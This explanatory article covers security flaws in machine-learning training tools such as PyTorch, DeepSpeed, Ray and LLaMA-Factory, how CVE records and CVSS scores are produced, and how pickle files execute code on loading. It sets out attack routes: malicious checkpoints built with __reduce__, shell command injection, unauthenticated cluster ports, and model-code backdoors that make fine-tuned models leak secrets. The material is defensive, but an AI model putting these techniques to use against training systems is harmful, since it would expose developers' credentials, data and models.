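# Vulnerabilities in deep learning training software: what CVE records show about the security of machine learning infrastructure

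## Training software, its trust boundaries and the CVE list

Deep learning training software is the set of programs people use to build and adapt neural networks. It usually centres on a library such as PyTorch, which compares a network's output with the desired output and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Other tools fetch published models, start the work on many processors at once, share a cluster of machines among users, or provide a web interface for people who would rather not write code. Nearly all of these tools depend on packages that other people wrote. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measured a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that runs from data collection to the serving of a finished model. The stack pulled in 11,508 packages and came to roughly 392 million lines of code.

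Code on that scale contains mistakes, and some of them are security flaws. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can use to read or change what they should not, or to stop the product from working. The formal definition is broader, and people dispute borderline cases. An exploit is the code or series of steps that takes advantage of the weakness. A patch is the change that removes it, which users normally receive in a new version. Many vulnerabilities in training tools lead to remote code execution (RCE), in which someone without legitimate access gets a machine to run code of their choice.

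The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program keeps a public list of such flaws. Each entry has an identifier, the CVE ID, and a structured description, the CVE record. Authorised organisations assign the IDs, each within a stated scope, under the Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Many of these organisations supply the affected software. The ID lets people confirm that they are discussing the same flaw, even when other databases number it differently. For example, AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a flaw in LLaMA-Factory, a tool for adapting language models, as AVID-2026-R1560. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1575* (2026), an entry from a database of Python advisories, describes the same flaw, which is identified in both cases by the CVE ID CVE-2024-52803. A separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), numbers types of flaw, so CWE-94 stands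 for code injection in any product.

The CVE list covers only some of the security problems that developers run into. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used keywords and a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions about AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub, and fewer than 0.1% of them had a CVE ID. Many of these discussions probably cover the same flaws as others, or no distinct flaw, so the total doesn't show how many CVE records are missing.

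### One fine-tuning job

Suppose a developer at an insurance company wants a language model that drafts replies to claims. Training one from scratch would cost too much, so she takes a model that someone else has trained and fine-tunes it, which means she continues its training on a smaller set of her own examples.

A developer who downloads one of the roughly 2.1 million models that the Hugging Face Hub website hosted in January 2026 can load it with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for this purpose. The download is a folder that contains weights, a configuration, a tokenizer (which cuts text into units the model can process) and sometimes Python code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that older networks consisted of standard layers that a configuration file could describe in full, whereas a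 model with a new internal mechanism needs a program to specify how the weights fit together. If the developer turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`, Transformers runs that program with the developer's privileges, so it can do anything on the machine that the developer can. Such code is common. Siddiq and colleagues analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code across five platforms. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face required the option.

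The weights can be dangerous too, depending on the format. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) lists Python's pickle format, common for PyTorch models, among those that can carry code, and safetensors among those that hold only weights. The Hub scans uploaded files, but Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* says the scan is not foolproof. The developer therefore has to trust the model's author and is also exposed to anyone who has stolen the author's password. Siddiq and colleagues describe a circular arrangement in which users rely on the platform's reputation, the platform relies on contributors to publish safely, and contributors rely on the platform to check and isolate what they upload.

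She then combines the company's own claim letters with a public dataset, which she loads through Hugging Face's `datasets` library. Public datasets could once include their own Python loading scripts. Version 4.0.0 of the library dropped support for these scripts, which confused users whose old datasets stopped loading, as in the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003*. The change removed one way for a stranger's code to get into the job, but she still has to trust whoever compiled the examples.

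She then edits a settings file, which names the base model, the dataset, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the folder for results. With LLaMA-Factory, she could enter these in a web page instead. Many settings are plain data, but some contain commands that the software will run. For example, the file that describes a cluster for Ray, a framework for spreading Python work over many machines, has a field for commands to run on each machine during set-up. People copy settings files from tutorials and colleagues, and a web form accepts values from anyone who can open it. The developer is therefore trusting whoever wrote the values, whether or not she realizes it.

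The job is too large for one GPU, the chip that does most of the training arithmetic, so she launches it on several machines with `torchrun`, PyTorch's launcher. According to its manual page, *torchrun (Elastic Launch)*, she starts it with the same arguments on every machine, and it creates one worker process per GPU. The workers find one another at an agreed network address, on port 29400 by default, and then exchange updates as they train. The workers also get settings from environment variables, named values that a process inherits when it starts. One of these, `PYTHON_EXEC`, determines which program runs the training script.

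That network traffic has very little protection. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6.0, states that the distributed features are intended only for internal communication. They have no authorisation or encryption, for speed. They accept connections from anywhere and "execute the workload sent without performing any checks", so anyone on the network can run code with the privileges of the person who started the job. TensorFlow, Google's counterpart to PyTorch, has a server that is also intended only for internal use. At this step, the developer is trusting every user and machine on the network.

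While the job runs, she watches a dashboard. If the company manages its cluster with Ray, the dashboard is a web page showing what the machines are doing, and it runs alongside the service that accepts new jobs. Ray's *Security* warns that anybody who can reach the relevant ports can execute arbitrary code on the cluster. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) acknowledges that the open-source version had until then enforced no authentication between a user's browser and the dashboard. Ray has since added a shared secret token. Without it, the dashboard's safety depended on a firewall or proxy that somebody else had to set up.

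The last step is saving a checkpoint, which the job does at intervals, often to rented cloud storage such as Amazon's S3. PyTorch's standard example stores the model's weights, the number of passes through the data so far, the current error, and the state of the optimizer, the part of the program that decides how to change the weights. Long jobs often fail. When a worker fails, `torchrun` stops and restarts all the workers, and the script recommended in its manual begins by loading the latest checkpoint. Anyone who can write to the storage folder can therefore choose the file that the workers open at the next restart, even without access to the training machines.

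### What the process can reach

A training process runs with the rights of the user who started it, and training requires many of them. The process reads private data and can connect to the other machines in the job. It holds credentials for the cloud storage where it saves checkpoints, and perhaps tokens for the Hub and an experiment tracker such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, which logs the settings and results of each run. Any code an attacker gets into the process has the same access.

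Credentials are an obvious target for attackers, because they still work after the training job ends and give access to other systems. Early in 2026 attackers published a tampered release of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call language models. Cesarano and Monperrus report that it sent out cloud credentials, SSH keys (which let their holder log in to other machines) and secrets from Kubernetes, a system for managing clusters. Training machines often hold the same kinds of secrets, although LiteLLM is not a training tool and the attackers got in through its release process.

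Training data is itself valuable. Li and colleagues write that fine-tuning datasets routinely contain API keys, personal identifiers and financial records, and they cite a 2024 inspection in which South Korea's privacy regulator found national ID and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers. Disconnecting the training machine from the internet does not necessarily protect this data. In their experiments, malicious code supplied with a model made it memorise secrets during fine-tuning, and the researchers then recovered the secrets by querying the finished model. The success rate was above 98% in their default set-up.

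GPUs are expensive, so attackers have a reason to steal time on them. PyTorch's developers call their GPU test machines "a lucrative target for resource misuse" and require approval before an outside contributor's code runs on them.

Unlike an ordinary server, a training machine produces model weights, which an attacker who controls the training process can alter. With conventional software, an independent party can sometimes rebuild the program from source and check that the two copies match bit for bit. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that this check fails for trained models, because two untampered runs of the same procedure also produce different weights. A tampered checkpoint from a compromised cluster can even have valid provenance records, since the legitimate system produced it.

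Altering a model through a software flaw differs from attacking its behaviour directly, as in data poisoning or adversarial inputs. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines data poisoning as changing the training data or feedback so that the model learns what the attacker wants. An adversarial input is crafted to make a finished model err. In both cases the training software may work as intended, and no new version of PyTorch would repair the damage. Flaws in training software are mistakes or risky choices in ordinary code, of kinds that security engineers knew long before deep learning, and a patch or a changed setting can usually remove them. An attacker who uses such a flaw to break into a training machine may also poison the data there.

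### Trust boundaries and the three routes to code execution

A trust boundary separates the inputs a program trusts from those it must treat as possibly hostile. The developer in the example probably draws it in a different place from the people who wrote her tools. She thinks of a model as data, a setting as a preference and the cluster as company property. PyTorch's developers write that "models are programs" and that running an untrusted one amounts to running untrusted code. The guidance for Apache Spark, a data-processing system with its own machine learning library, extends this principle to loading models in PyTorch, TensorFlow and scikit-learn. Ray's developers assume a safe network and trusted code, and their software does not try to isolate jobs on the same cluster from each other.

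These tools largely rely on the people who run them to secure the trust boundary. This is defensible for software designed to run code, since Ray, for example, cannot distinguish a tuning experiment from an attack. But when operators don't know that they are responsible for securing the boundary, an attacker can get code onto the machine by three main routes: a loaded file, an injected setting or a reachable service.

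In an attack through a loaded file, the attacker prepares a model, checkpoint or dataset and waits for someone to open it, so the attacker needs no connection to the victim's network. The file either includes a program, as with custom model code, or uses a format such as pickle, which can name functions to call during loading. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a February 2024 disclosure of roughly one hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw in PyTorch up to version 2.5.1 through which a file could lead to code execution even when the user had taken the precaution of telling PyTorch to load only weights. Version 2.6.0 contains the patch.

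An injected setting is a value, such as a name or a path, that the tool should treat as plain data but that the computer interprets as a command or program code. CVE-2024-52803, the LLaMA-Factory flaw listed under several numbers, is an example. The tool passed user input, without cleaning it, to the operating system's shell, the program that carries out typed commands. Some characters have a special meaning in a shell, so a value containing them can end the intended command and begin another. Version 0.9.1 fixed the flaw.

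An attacker who finds a dashboard, job server or worker port that accepts work from anyone can attack it by submitting work, without needing a malicious file or a malformed value. The software is then working as designed, so people disagree about whether this is a vulnerability. Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063* describes code execution through PyTorch's distributed features and includes a note that multiple parties dispute the record because they consider the behaviour intended.

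These routes often combine, as in two vulnerabilities in LLaMA-Factory's web interface. In INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53002* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the attacker enters a checkpoint path in the web page, and the training process loads a file from that location without the safeguard that restricts loading to weights. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58116* (2026) covers versions up to 0.9.5, in which the attacker enters a model path. Transformers then fetches the model and runs its code, because LLaMA-Factory hardcoded `trust_remote_code` to "true". In both cases, the service accepts a setting that points to a file. A login page would have kept strangers out, and a check on the path or a loader that refused to run code would have stopped the attack even from someone with access.

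## What a CVE record contains and how it is made

A CVE record for a training tool often begins with a private report. A researcher who finds, for example, that a launcher passes part of a settings file to the shell will usually tell the tool's maintainers first, so that attackers don't learn of the flaw before there is a fix. Some researchers instead go through a bug bounty firm, which pays for reports, checks them and contacts the maintainers. The parties often agree on an embargo, a period when nobody publishes details while the maintainers work on a fix.

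The CVE Program has no disclosure policy of its own and sets no deadline for the fix, so this stage can take months. *(0Day) Hugging Face Accelerate Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), published by the bug bounty provider Zero Day Initiative, gives the dates for one case. Zero Day Initiative reported a flaw in Accelerate, a library for running PyTorch code on several GPUs, to another firm's bounty programme on 3 September 2025. It published the flaw 106 days later, on 18 December, with the label "0Day", which it uses when no fix is available.

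### First refusal and the 72-hour limits

During the embargo, the researcher or the maintainers ask for a CVE ID. Under version 4.2.0 of the Program's rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, the CNA whose scope fits the product most closely gets the first chance to assign one. This right of first refusal often belongs to the supplier. The CNA should assign an ID, whether or not a fix exists, if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, expects the flaw to become public and has the product within its scope. It may not base its decision solely on the type of technology, machine learning included.

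Training tools reuse so much of one another's code that the closest CNA is not always obvious. If a supplier finds that the flaw is in a package its product depends on, it must notify that package's supplier and, if that supplier is a CNA, let it decide first.

If the closest CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) declines to assign an ID while the flaw is still private, the researcher's next step depends on the reason. If the CNA denies that there is a vulnerability, the researcher has to use the CVE Program's dispute procedure. If it accepts the flaw but won't assign an ID, the researcher can take the request to a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE, the US nonprofit that also acts as the Program's secretariat. A requester that is also a CNA with a suitable scope can assign the ID itself.

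Once a flaw is public, the rules give the closest CNA 72 hours to respond. If it refuses or does not respond, a Root (an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs) must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign an ID within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. A public flaw should have an ID in about six days if somebody asks for one and everyone follows the rules.

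Version 4.2.0 also added a rule that a CNA loses its right of first refusal if every route it offers for requests comes with terms that restrict the actions needed to assign IDs and publish records. For example, a supplier that made every finder sign a permanent confidentiality agreement would lose this right.

The CNA then reserves an ID, setting a number aside without publishing anything about the flaw. CNAs can reserve numbers in batches before they have specific flaws to assign them to, so a reservation date doesn't show when someone found or reported a flaw. The year in the ID is also weak evidence of these dates, because it can be the year of reservation, disclosure or publication. For example, CVE-2025-15379, a flaw in the experiment tracker MLflow, became public in March 2026.

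When the embargo ends, the supplier normally releases its advisory, and the CNA publishes the record. The advisory, or some other public account of the flaw, must appear before the record or at the same time, because a flaw may not be first disclosed in a CVE record alone. If the CNA has made the ID public, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. If it misses that 72-hour deadline, a Root can have a CNA of last resort publish the record. If another party has revealed the ID, the CNA should publish the record within 72 hours of finding out.

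### What a record must contain

A CVE record needs only a few pieces of information. It must identify at least one product that the flaw affects or may affect, using details such as names, versions and dates. It must also include a description in English, at least one link to another public page about the flaw, and the flaw's type or cause, preferably as a CWE number. Since version 4.2.0, a CNA that can't yet determine the type may leave it open, but must add it once it has enough information.

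The CNA should also identify the versions that contain a fix and give enough detail about functions, commands or components to distinguish the flaw from similar ones, but neither is required. A severity score and a link to the code that repaired the flaw aren't required either. A record can therefore meet every rule and still leave readers unable to tell whether they ever run the vulnerable part of the program.

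CNAs can change a record after publication. They should correct material errors and note a fix when one becomes available, and they can mark a record as disputed or reject it.

### Who assigns the IDs for training tools

Microsoft assigns IDs for DeepSpeed, its library for training models across many GPUs, and NVIDIA does so for NeMo, its framework for building language and speech models. Many smaller projects have no CNA of their own. If they keep their code on GitHub, their maintainers can write an advisory there and ask GitHub, which is a CNA, for an ID.

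Bug bounty firms also act as CNAs. One of them, huntr, pays for reports of flaws in machine learning software. It supplied the links and the weakness type in NVD's *CVE-2025-15379* (2026), the entry for the MLflow flaw. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosures, can assign IDs for the cases it handles. Researchers often turn to it when a supplier doesn't answer or when several suppliers have to act together.

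After publication, other databases copy the record and adapt it. A CVE record typically names a supplier and a product, but software that checks a developer's machine for vulnerable packages needs the exact package name and version numbers used on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. GitHub's advisory database provides these, as does one kept by the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA), the group that maintains Python's packaging tools. OSV converts entries from both databases, along with CVE records, into a common format. Each entry has its own ID and lists the CVE ID as an alias. GitHub assigns some CVE IDs itself as a CNA, but its database also includes flaws whose IDs were assigned by other CNAs, so an entry there does not mean that GitHub investigated the flaw.

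### CVE-2024-43497, field by field

A flaw in DeepSpeed shows how little information can pass through this system. Microsoft's advisory, *DeepSpeed Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2024), credits a researcher with the username cyfra07 with finding the flaw and reporting it through huntr. Huntr can assign IDs, but Microsoft assigned this one as the CNA with the closest scope. The table gives the record's contents, as reproduced in full in GCVE's *CVE-2024-43497* (2024), an entry in a European vulnerability database.

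| Field | Content | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| ID reserved | 14 August 2024 | Microsoft |
| Record published | 8 October 2024 | Microsoft |
| Title | DeepSpeed Remote Code Execution Vulnerability | Microsoft |
| Description | The same five words | Microsoft |
| Affected versions | From 0.1.1 up to, but not including, 0.15.1 | Microsoft |
| Weakness | CWE-77, command injection | Microsoft |
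| Severity | CVSS 3.1 score of 8.4 (High) | Microsoft |
| Reference | A link to Microsoft's advisory | Microsoft |
| Assessment for setting priorities | No known exploitation; attack hard to automate; total technical impact | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |

The dates in a CVE record are easy to misread. Microsoft reserved the number CVE-2024-43497 on 14 August, but *CVE-2024-43497*, a page by the security company Wiz, gives that as the day the flaw was first reported. The record has no field for the date of the report. Microsoft dated its disclosure 07:00 UTC on 8 October and published the record at 17:35 the same day, within the 24 hours that the rules now recommend.

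The most informative part of the record is CWE-77, the category for command injection, which also covers the LLaMA-Factory flaw described earlier. It doesn't identify which input is vulnerable. In DeepSpeed that could be a setting, a file name, an environment variable or the name of a machine in the cluster, and who could attack depends on which one it is.

Later updates to the record didn't change its description, score or weakness type. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-43497* (2024), a copy kept by Luxembourg's incident response centre, preserves the record as it stood on 18 October 2024. By Microsoft's last update, on 19 August 2026, the file format had changed and the link to the advisory had gained the label "patch".

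Other databases added package names and version lists but no explanation. GitHub's *GHSA-8cp5-3rf8-8gfh* (2024) appeared about an hour after the CVE record, and GitHub's staff reviewed it nine days later. It has the same five-word description, as does PyPA's entry, which OSV republishes as *PYSEC-2024-109* (2024). In CIRCL's *PYSEC-2024-109* (2024), a copy of the PyPA data, the link marked "FIX" leads to Microsoft's advisory, which contains no code. GitLab's *CVE-2024-43497* (2024) links to the GitHub, PyPA, Microsoft and NVD entries. All these entries derive from Microsoft's notice, so a developer who finds the flaw in several databases has not found several independent confirmations of it.

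Microsoft's record and OSV's *CVE-2024-43497* (2024) differ on the oldest vulnerable version. Microsoft's range starts at 0.1.1, whereas OSV's includes every earlier release and lists 0.1.0. The difference hardly matters now, but it shows that databases can alter a record's content when they convert it.

### The missing commit

The record doesn't link to the commit, the code change that removed the flaw. Microsoft's advisory links to the release page for version 0.15.1. The notes for that version, in DeepSpeed (2024), list 22 changes but don't mention a vulnerability or the CVE ID. Change 6490, titled "Safe usage of popen", is probably the fix.

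Popen is Python's standard way to start another program. A developer can give it a line of text to run through the shell, which acts on any special characters in the text, or a list containing the program followed by its arguments. No shell reads the list, so a special character in a file name remains an ordinary part of the name. DeepSpeed's March 2026 fix for two leftover shell calls supports the identification, because its commit message describes the rest of the code as using lists "after the CVE-2024-43497 fix".

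The release notes for version 0.15.1 are dated 4 September 2024, 34 days before the advisory. During that time, anyone could compare the repaired code with the old version, but users had no notice that the update mattered for security. Suppliers accept this risk when they develop in public, and they often give fixes vague titles to reduce it. According to its advisory, Microsoft knew of no exploitation when it disclosed the flaw.

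It's less clear that 0.15.1 fixed the problem completely. The notes for the next version, 0.15.2, list a change called "Avoid security issues of subprocess shell", which DeepSpeed numbered 6498, eight after the probable fix. Snyk, a company that tracks flaws in open-source packages, has two relevant entries. *Arbitrary Command Injection Affecting deepspeed package* (2024) covers CVE-2024-43497 and recommends 0.15.1. *Command Injection Affecting deepspeed package* (2024) describes several places where DeepSpeed passed unsanitised input to a shell, recommends 0.15.2 and has no CVE ID. The flaws in the second entry may be separate, or they may be ones the first fix missed. The public descriptions don't give enough detail to tell.

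In version 0.15.2, Krishnamoorthy's *Fix subprocess error* also restored the shell for the AMD commands. The new method had broken a command that DeepSpeed uses to identify AMD graphics chips, because the command relied on the shell to expand a wildcard. The March 2026 change removed the shell again, although, according to its message, the commands used fixed paths that a user could not control. In May 2026, DeepSpeed's *fix* for a data-analysis script replaced another shell call, which an AI-based scanner had rated critical. That call included a name taken from the user's dataset configuration or file paths.

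A DeepSpeed user could learn from the record alone that a serious flaw existed, that it involved commands, that the attack was local and that 0.15.1 was the version to install. This is nearly enough for someone who can upgrade at once. A user who has to keep an older version for a long training run would also want to know which function is vulnerable, whether her job calls it, and whether changing a setting would avoid the problem. Neither the record nor the advisory includes this information.

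Other CNAs provide much more detail. For the MLflow flaw, GitLab's *CVE-2025-15379* (2026) names the vulnerable function, the deployment setting that exposes it and the file in the model folder that contains the hostile text. It also links to the commit that fixed the flaw and to the bounty report. An MLflow user can check their own setup against this description in a few minutes. The extra detail also helps attackers, which is the usual argument for brevity, but the fixed code of an open-source tool is public anyway.

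### How CVSS produces 7.8, 8.4 and 9.8

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) combines several ratings of a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which was used for DeepSpeed, the scorer rates how far the flaw lets an attacker read data (confidentiality), change it (integrity) or stop the system from working (availability). The scorer also rates how hard the attack is, based on how the attacker reaches the flaw (the attack vector), how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to do something. A further rating, called scope, records whether the damage extends to a part of the system under separate security control. The formula below applies only when it does not, which is true of the cases here.

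Each choice has a fixed weight. A high impact counts as 0.56, and code execution normally means a high impact on all three properties, so

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873

The second part multiplies the weights for the difficulty of the attack:

Exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction

A network attack vector has a weight of 0.85 and a local one 0.55. Low complexity has a weight of 0.77. "No privileges" and "no user interaction" each have a weight of 0.85, while "low privileges" and "user interaction required" each have a weight of 0.62. For a local, low-complexity attack that requires an ordinary account (low privileges) but no user interaction, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.835. The base score is the sum of the impact and exploitability scores, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. In this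 example, 5.873 + 1.835 = 7.708, which rounds up to 7.8.

| Vector | Privileges needed | User interaction | Exploitability | Sum with impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Low | None | 1.835 | 7.708 | 7.8 |
| Local | None | Required | 1.835 | 7.708 | 7.8 |
| Local | None | None | 2.515 | 8.388 | 8.4 |
| Network | None | Required | 2.835 | 8.708 | 8.8 |
| Network | None | None | 3.887 | 9.760 | 9.8 |

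FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, chose the constants only to make the scores roughly match experts' rankings of flaws. The decimal place suggests more precision than the method has. Only a few weights are available, so changing a single answer can move the score by half a point or more.

Microsoft and the NVD scored the DeepSpeed vulnerability CVE-2024-43497 differently. Microsoft gave it 8.4 because it judged that an attacker needs no privileges, while NVD staff judged that an attacker needs low privileges and gave it 7.8. Both scores fall in the High band, which runs from 7.0 to 8.9. GCVE's copy of the NVD data includes both scores and names the source of each. Many other pages show only one. GitLab, OSV and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-43497* (2024) all use the NVD's 7.8, even though the CVE record itself contains only Microsoft's 8.4.

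Microsoft had better information because it had the report and the code, while the NVD's analysts probably worked from the public notice. The analysts entered a code for the weakness type that means they had too little information, although Microsoft had already given CWE-77. They may still be right about privileges, since a local attacker usually needs an account on the machine. Without a description of the attack, an outsider can't tell which score is correct.

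Microsoft also calculated a temporal score, which adjusts the base score for circumstances that change over time. It multiplied 8.4 by 0.91 because nobody had demonstrated a working exploit and by 0.95 because an official fix existed, then rounded up to 7.3. The flaw therefore has three legitimate scores, and whether a policy such as "patch everything above 8 within a week" covers it depends on which score is used.

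### Why a "remote" flaw can have a local vector

Microsoft's title calls the DeepSpeed flaw "remote", yet both scores assume a local vector. Microsoft's advisory explains that the word "refers to the location of the attacker" and that the attack itself takes place on the victim's machine, where the attacker or the victim has to run something. If someone in another country emails a developer a poisoned checkpoint and she loads it, the attacker is remote, but the vulnerable program only opens a file on a local disk, so the vector is local. Microsoft notes that some people prefer the term "arbitrary code execution" for such flaws, and that term would have caused less confusion here.

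The Zero Day Initiative uses "remote" in the same way in its notice on the Accelerate flaw. It refers to remote attackers, but adds that the target must open a malicious file or visit a malicious page.

The word "remote" misleads people. Cybersecurity Help's *Command Injection in Microsoft DeepSpeed* (2024) describes a remote attacker who sends crafted data to the application, and scores the flaw with a network vector, no privileges and no user interaction. Nothing in Microsoft's advisory supports that description or those scoring choices. The bulletin uses CVSS 4.0, but the same choices would produce a score of 9.8 under version 3.1, which has a different formula. An administrator who relied on the bulletin might shut down a cluster over a flaw that nobody could reach from outside.

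Scores for malicious files also vary with assumptions about how the file reaches the program. Flaws in how NeMo loads checkpoints have scores of 7.8, while CVE-2025-32434, the PyTorch flaw that undermined weights-only loading, has a score of 9.8. All of these flaws let a loaded file run code, so the impact part of their scores is the same, 5.873. The difference comes entirely from the exploitability part, which depends on those assumptions.

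FIRST's guidance for version 3.1 allows either set of assumptions. If a person downloads a file and then opens it in a separate program, as with a malicious office document, the scorer should choose a local vector. For a library, which other programs build on, the scorer should assume a reasonable worst case. With PyTorch, that could be a website that automatically loads every model its visitors upload. An attacker would then reach the flaw over the network, without an account or any action by another user. NeMo's scores are consistent with a user working with files on her own machine, although people can also build web services on NeMo.

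The two-point difference means very little for the developer at the insurance company who loads a downloaded checkpoint on a training machine, because either file would give the attacker her credentials and her data. A score of 7.8 also doesn't show what the attacker needs, because "low privileges, no user interaction" and "no privileges, user interaction required" have the same product in the scoring formula. The attacker could be a colleague with an account on a shared server or a stranger who needs someone to open a file. The vector string, a line of abbreviations printed beside the score, distinguishes the two cases. It lists a local vector as AV:L, low privileges as PR:L and required user interaction as UI:R.

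### The NVD after April 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the NVD, used to try to analyse every CVE record, adding a severity score, a weakness type and a standardised list of affected products. It stopped trying to cover every record on 15 April 2026 (NIST, 2026). Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year before. NIST analysed almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind.

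NIST now gives priority to flaws in the KEV catalog, CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It also prioritizes flaws in software that the US federal government uses and in "critical software" as defined under Executive Order 14028, a 2021 order on cybersecurity. All other records still appear in the NVD, but with the label "Lowest Priority" and no date for analysis. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to analyze a particular record, which it will do as resources allow.

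The backlog of unenriched records had been growing since early 2024. NIST moved every one that had entered the NVD before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", and it might not return to them. The backlog contained no flaws from the KEV catalog, because NIST has always handled those first. The DeepSpeed record wasn't in the backlog either, because NIST had finished analyzing it in October 2024.

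For the records it does enrich, NIST also no longer routinely calculates its own score when the CNA has provided one, and it reanalyses a modified record only if it knows that the change matters. A new flaw like the one in DeepSpeed would therefore probably have only the supplier's score. Having a single score avoids some confusion, but it removes a check on suppliers, who may prefer their flaws to look mild. In the DeepSpeed case, however, the supplier's score was the higher of the two.

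Training tools don't qualify for enrichment as a group. The KEV catalog lists individual flaws, so if attackers exploited one flaw in Ray, NIST would prioritize that record but not the other Ray records. Federal use is a more likely way for a whole tool to qualify, since US national laboratories train models with PyTorch and DeepSpeed, but it's unclear whether NIST counts such research computing.

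The definition of critical software mainly covers programs that run with elevated privileges, control access to data, or have direct or privileged access to networks and computing resources. NIST's categories include operating systems, web browsers, identity management and backup software, but not machine learning libraries. A cluster manager such as Ray could arguably qualify because of its access to computing resources, but the case for a library such as Transformers is weaker.

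Many new records for training tools will therefore probably contain only what the CNA wrote. Developers lose little if the CNA is as thorough as huntr was for MLflow. But a CNA may also omit the severity score, since the Program's rules don't require one, and NIST may never add it. Many companies set their scanners to raise an alarm only above a certain score, and these scanners can miss a dangerous flaw that has no score.

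## Code execution through model and checkpoint files

Many CVE records for training tools describe a checkpoint that runs code when someone loads it. The usual cause is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects such as lists of numbers, network layers and optimizers. Pickle turns an object into a sequence of bytes (serialization) and later turns the bytes back into an equivalent object (deserialization).

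### How pickle rebuilds an object

A pickle file is a list of instructions, called opcodes, for building an object. A small interpreter inside Python's loader, called a "virtual pickle machine" in Python's source code comments, executes each opcode once, in order, with no loops or conditions. Opcodes can add objects to a pile called the stack or take objects from it. The interpreter also has a memo, a numbered store for objects it will need again. When it reaches the STOP opcode, the object left on the stack is the result.

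The manual page for Python's *pickletools*, a module that lists the opcodes in a pickle file, uses a harmless file containing the pair (1, 2) as an example. The first opcode gives the version of the format. The next two put the numbers 1 and 2 on the stack, and a fourth replaces them with a pair. The last two copy the pair into the memo and stop execution.

Numbers and lists have their own opcodes, but pickle can't have one for every class a programmer might define. To save an object of such a class, Python can call the class's `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and the inputs, or arguments, that will recreate the object. Python writes the function's name and the arguments into the file. When the file is loaded, one opcode imports the function by name, others put the arguments on the stack, and the REDUCE opcode calls the function and leaves the result on the stack.

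The function named in the file is supposed to create the object, but by default the loader imports and calls any function the file names. For example, if a file names `print`, the Python function that displays text, and supplies "hello" as its argument, loading the file displays "hello".

| Opcode | What happens | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Python looks up the function `print` | `print` |
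| A text opcode | The word goes on the stack | `print`, "hello" |
| TUPLE1 | The machine wraps the word as a set of arguments | `print`, ("hello",) |
| REDUCE | Python calls `print`, and "hello" appears on the screen | `None` |
| STOP | The loader returns the result to the program | Empty |

The program that opened this file was supposed to load a model but received `None`, Python's value for "nothing". It can report an error, but only after the word has been printed. Python's manual page for the format, *pickle*, has a similar example in which the function passes a harmless command to the operating system, where an attacker would use a harmful one.

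A malicious file needs only the name of a function and the text to pass to it, because every copy of Python comes with functions that run commands or evaluate text as code. An attacker can make such a file by writing a class whose `__reduce__` method returns one of these functions and its text. The victim doesn't need a copy of the class, because Python saves only what the method returned.

Checking a loaded object can't protect a program, because the object doesn't exist until the opcodes have run. Suppose the developer at the insurance company writes a script that loads a checkpoint, checks that it contains weights with the right names and sizes, and rejects anything else. Any malicious call will have run before the check starts. The file may even pass, because a pickle can discard the result of that call and then build a valid model.

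A useful inspection therefore has to happen before the file is loaded. The pickletools module can list a file's opcodes without executing them, but the list takes some interpretation because ordinary PyTorch checkpoints also import and call functions to rebuild their contents. Alternatively, a program can limit which functions the loader may import, as restricted loading modes do.

Python's developers have known for decades that unpickling untrusted data is unsafe. Early versions of the loader checked whether a class was marked as safe to unpickle. Version 2.3, released in 2003, removed those checks and, according to comments in the source code, abandoned "any pretense" that loading pickles from untrusted parties might be safe. Nobody had done the security analysis needed to guarantee safety, and the developers saw no use that would justify the effort. The manual now tells users never to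 unpickle data that could have come from an untrusted source or been tampered with.

### Why checkpoints came to use pickle

Pickle is a reasonable format for files that a team writes for itself, but an odd one for files that people download from strangers. Teams have always written checkpoints for their own use. *Model persistence and checkpoints*, Fleuret's handout for a deep learning course, notes that checkpoints allow restarts and let someone adjust the training settings partway through a run.

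Resuming a training run properly requires more than the weights. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight and uses them to decide how far to move it. Without these averages, a job would take different steps after a restart. The checkpoint may also have to hold the learning rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and objects of the developer's own classes.

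Pickle can save most custom classes without extra code, while JSON, a common text format for data, can't represent them by default. Pickle can also record that two names refer to the same object, which JSON has no way to express. Recording this sharing matters for language models that use one table of weights for both input and output words.

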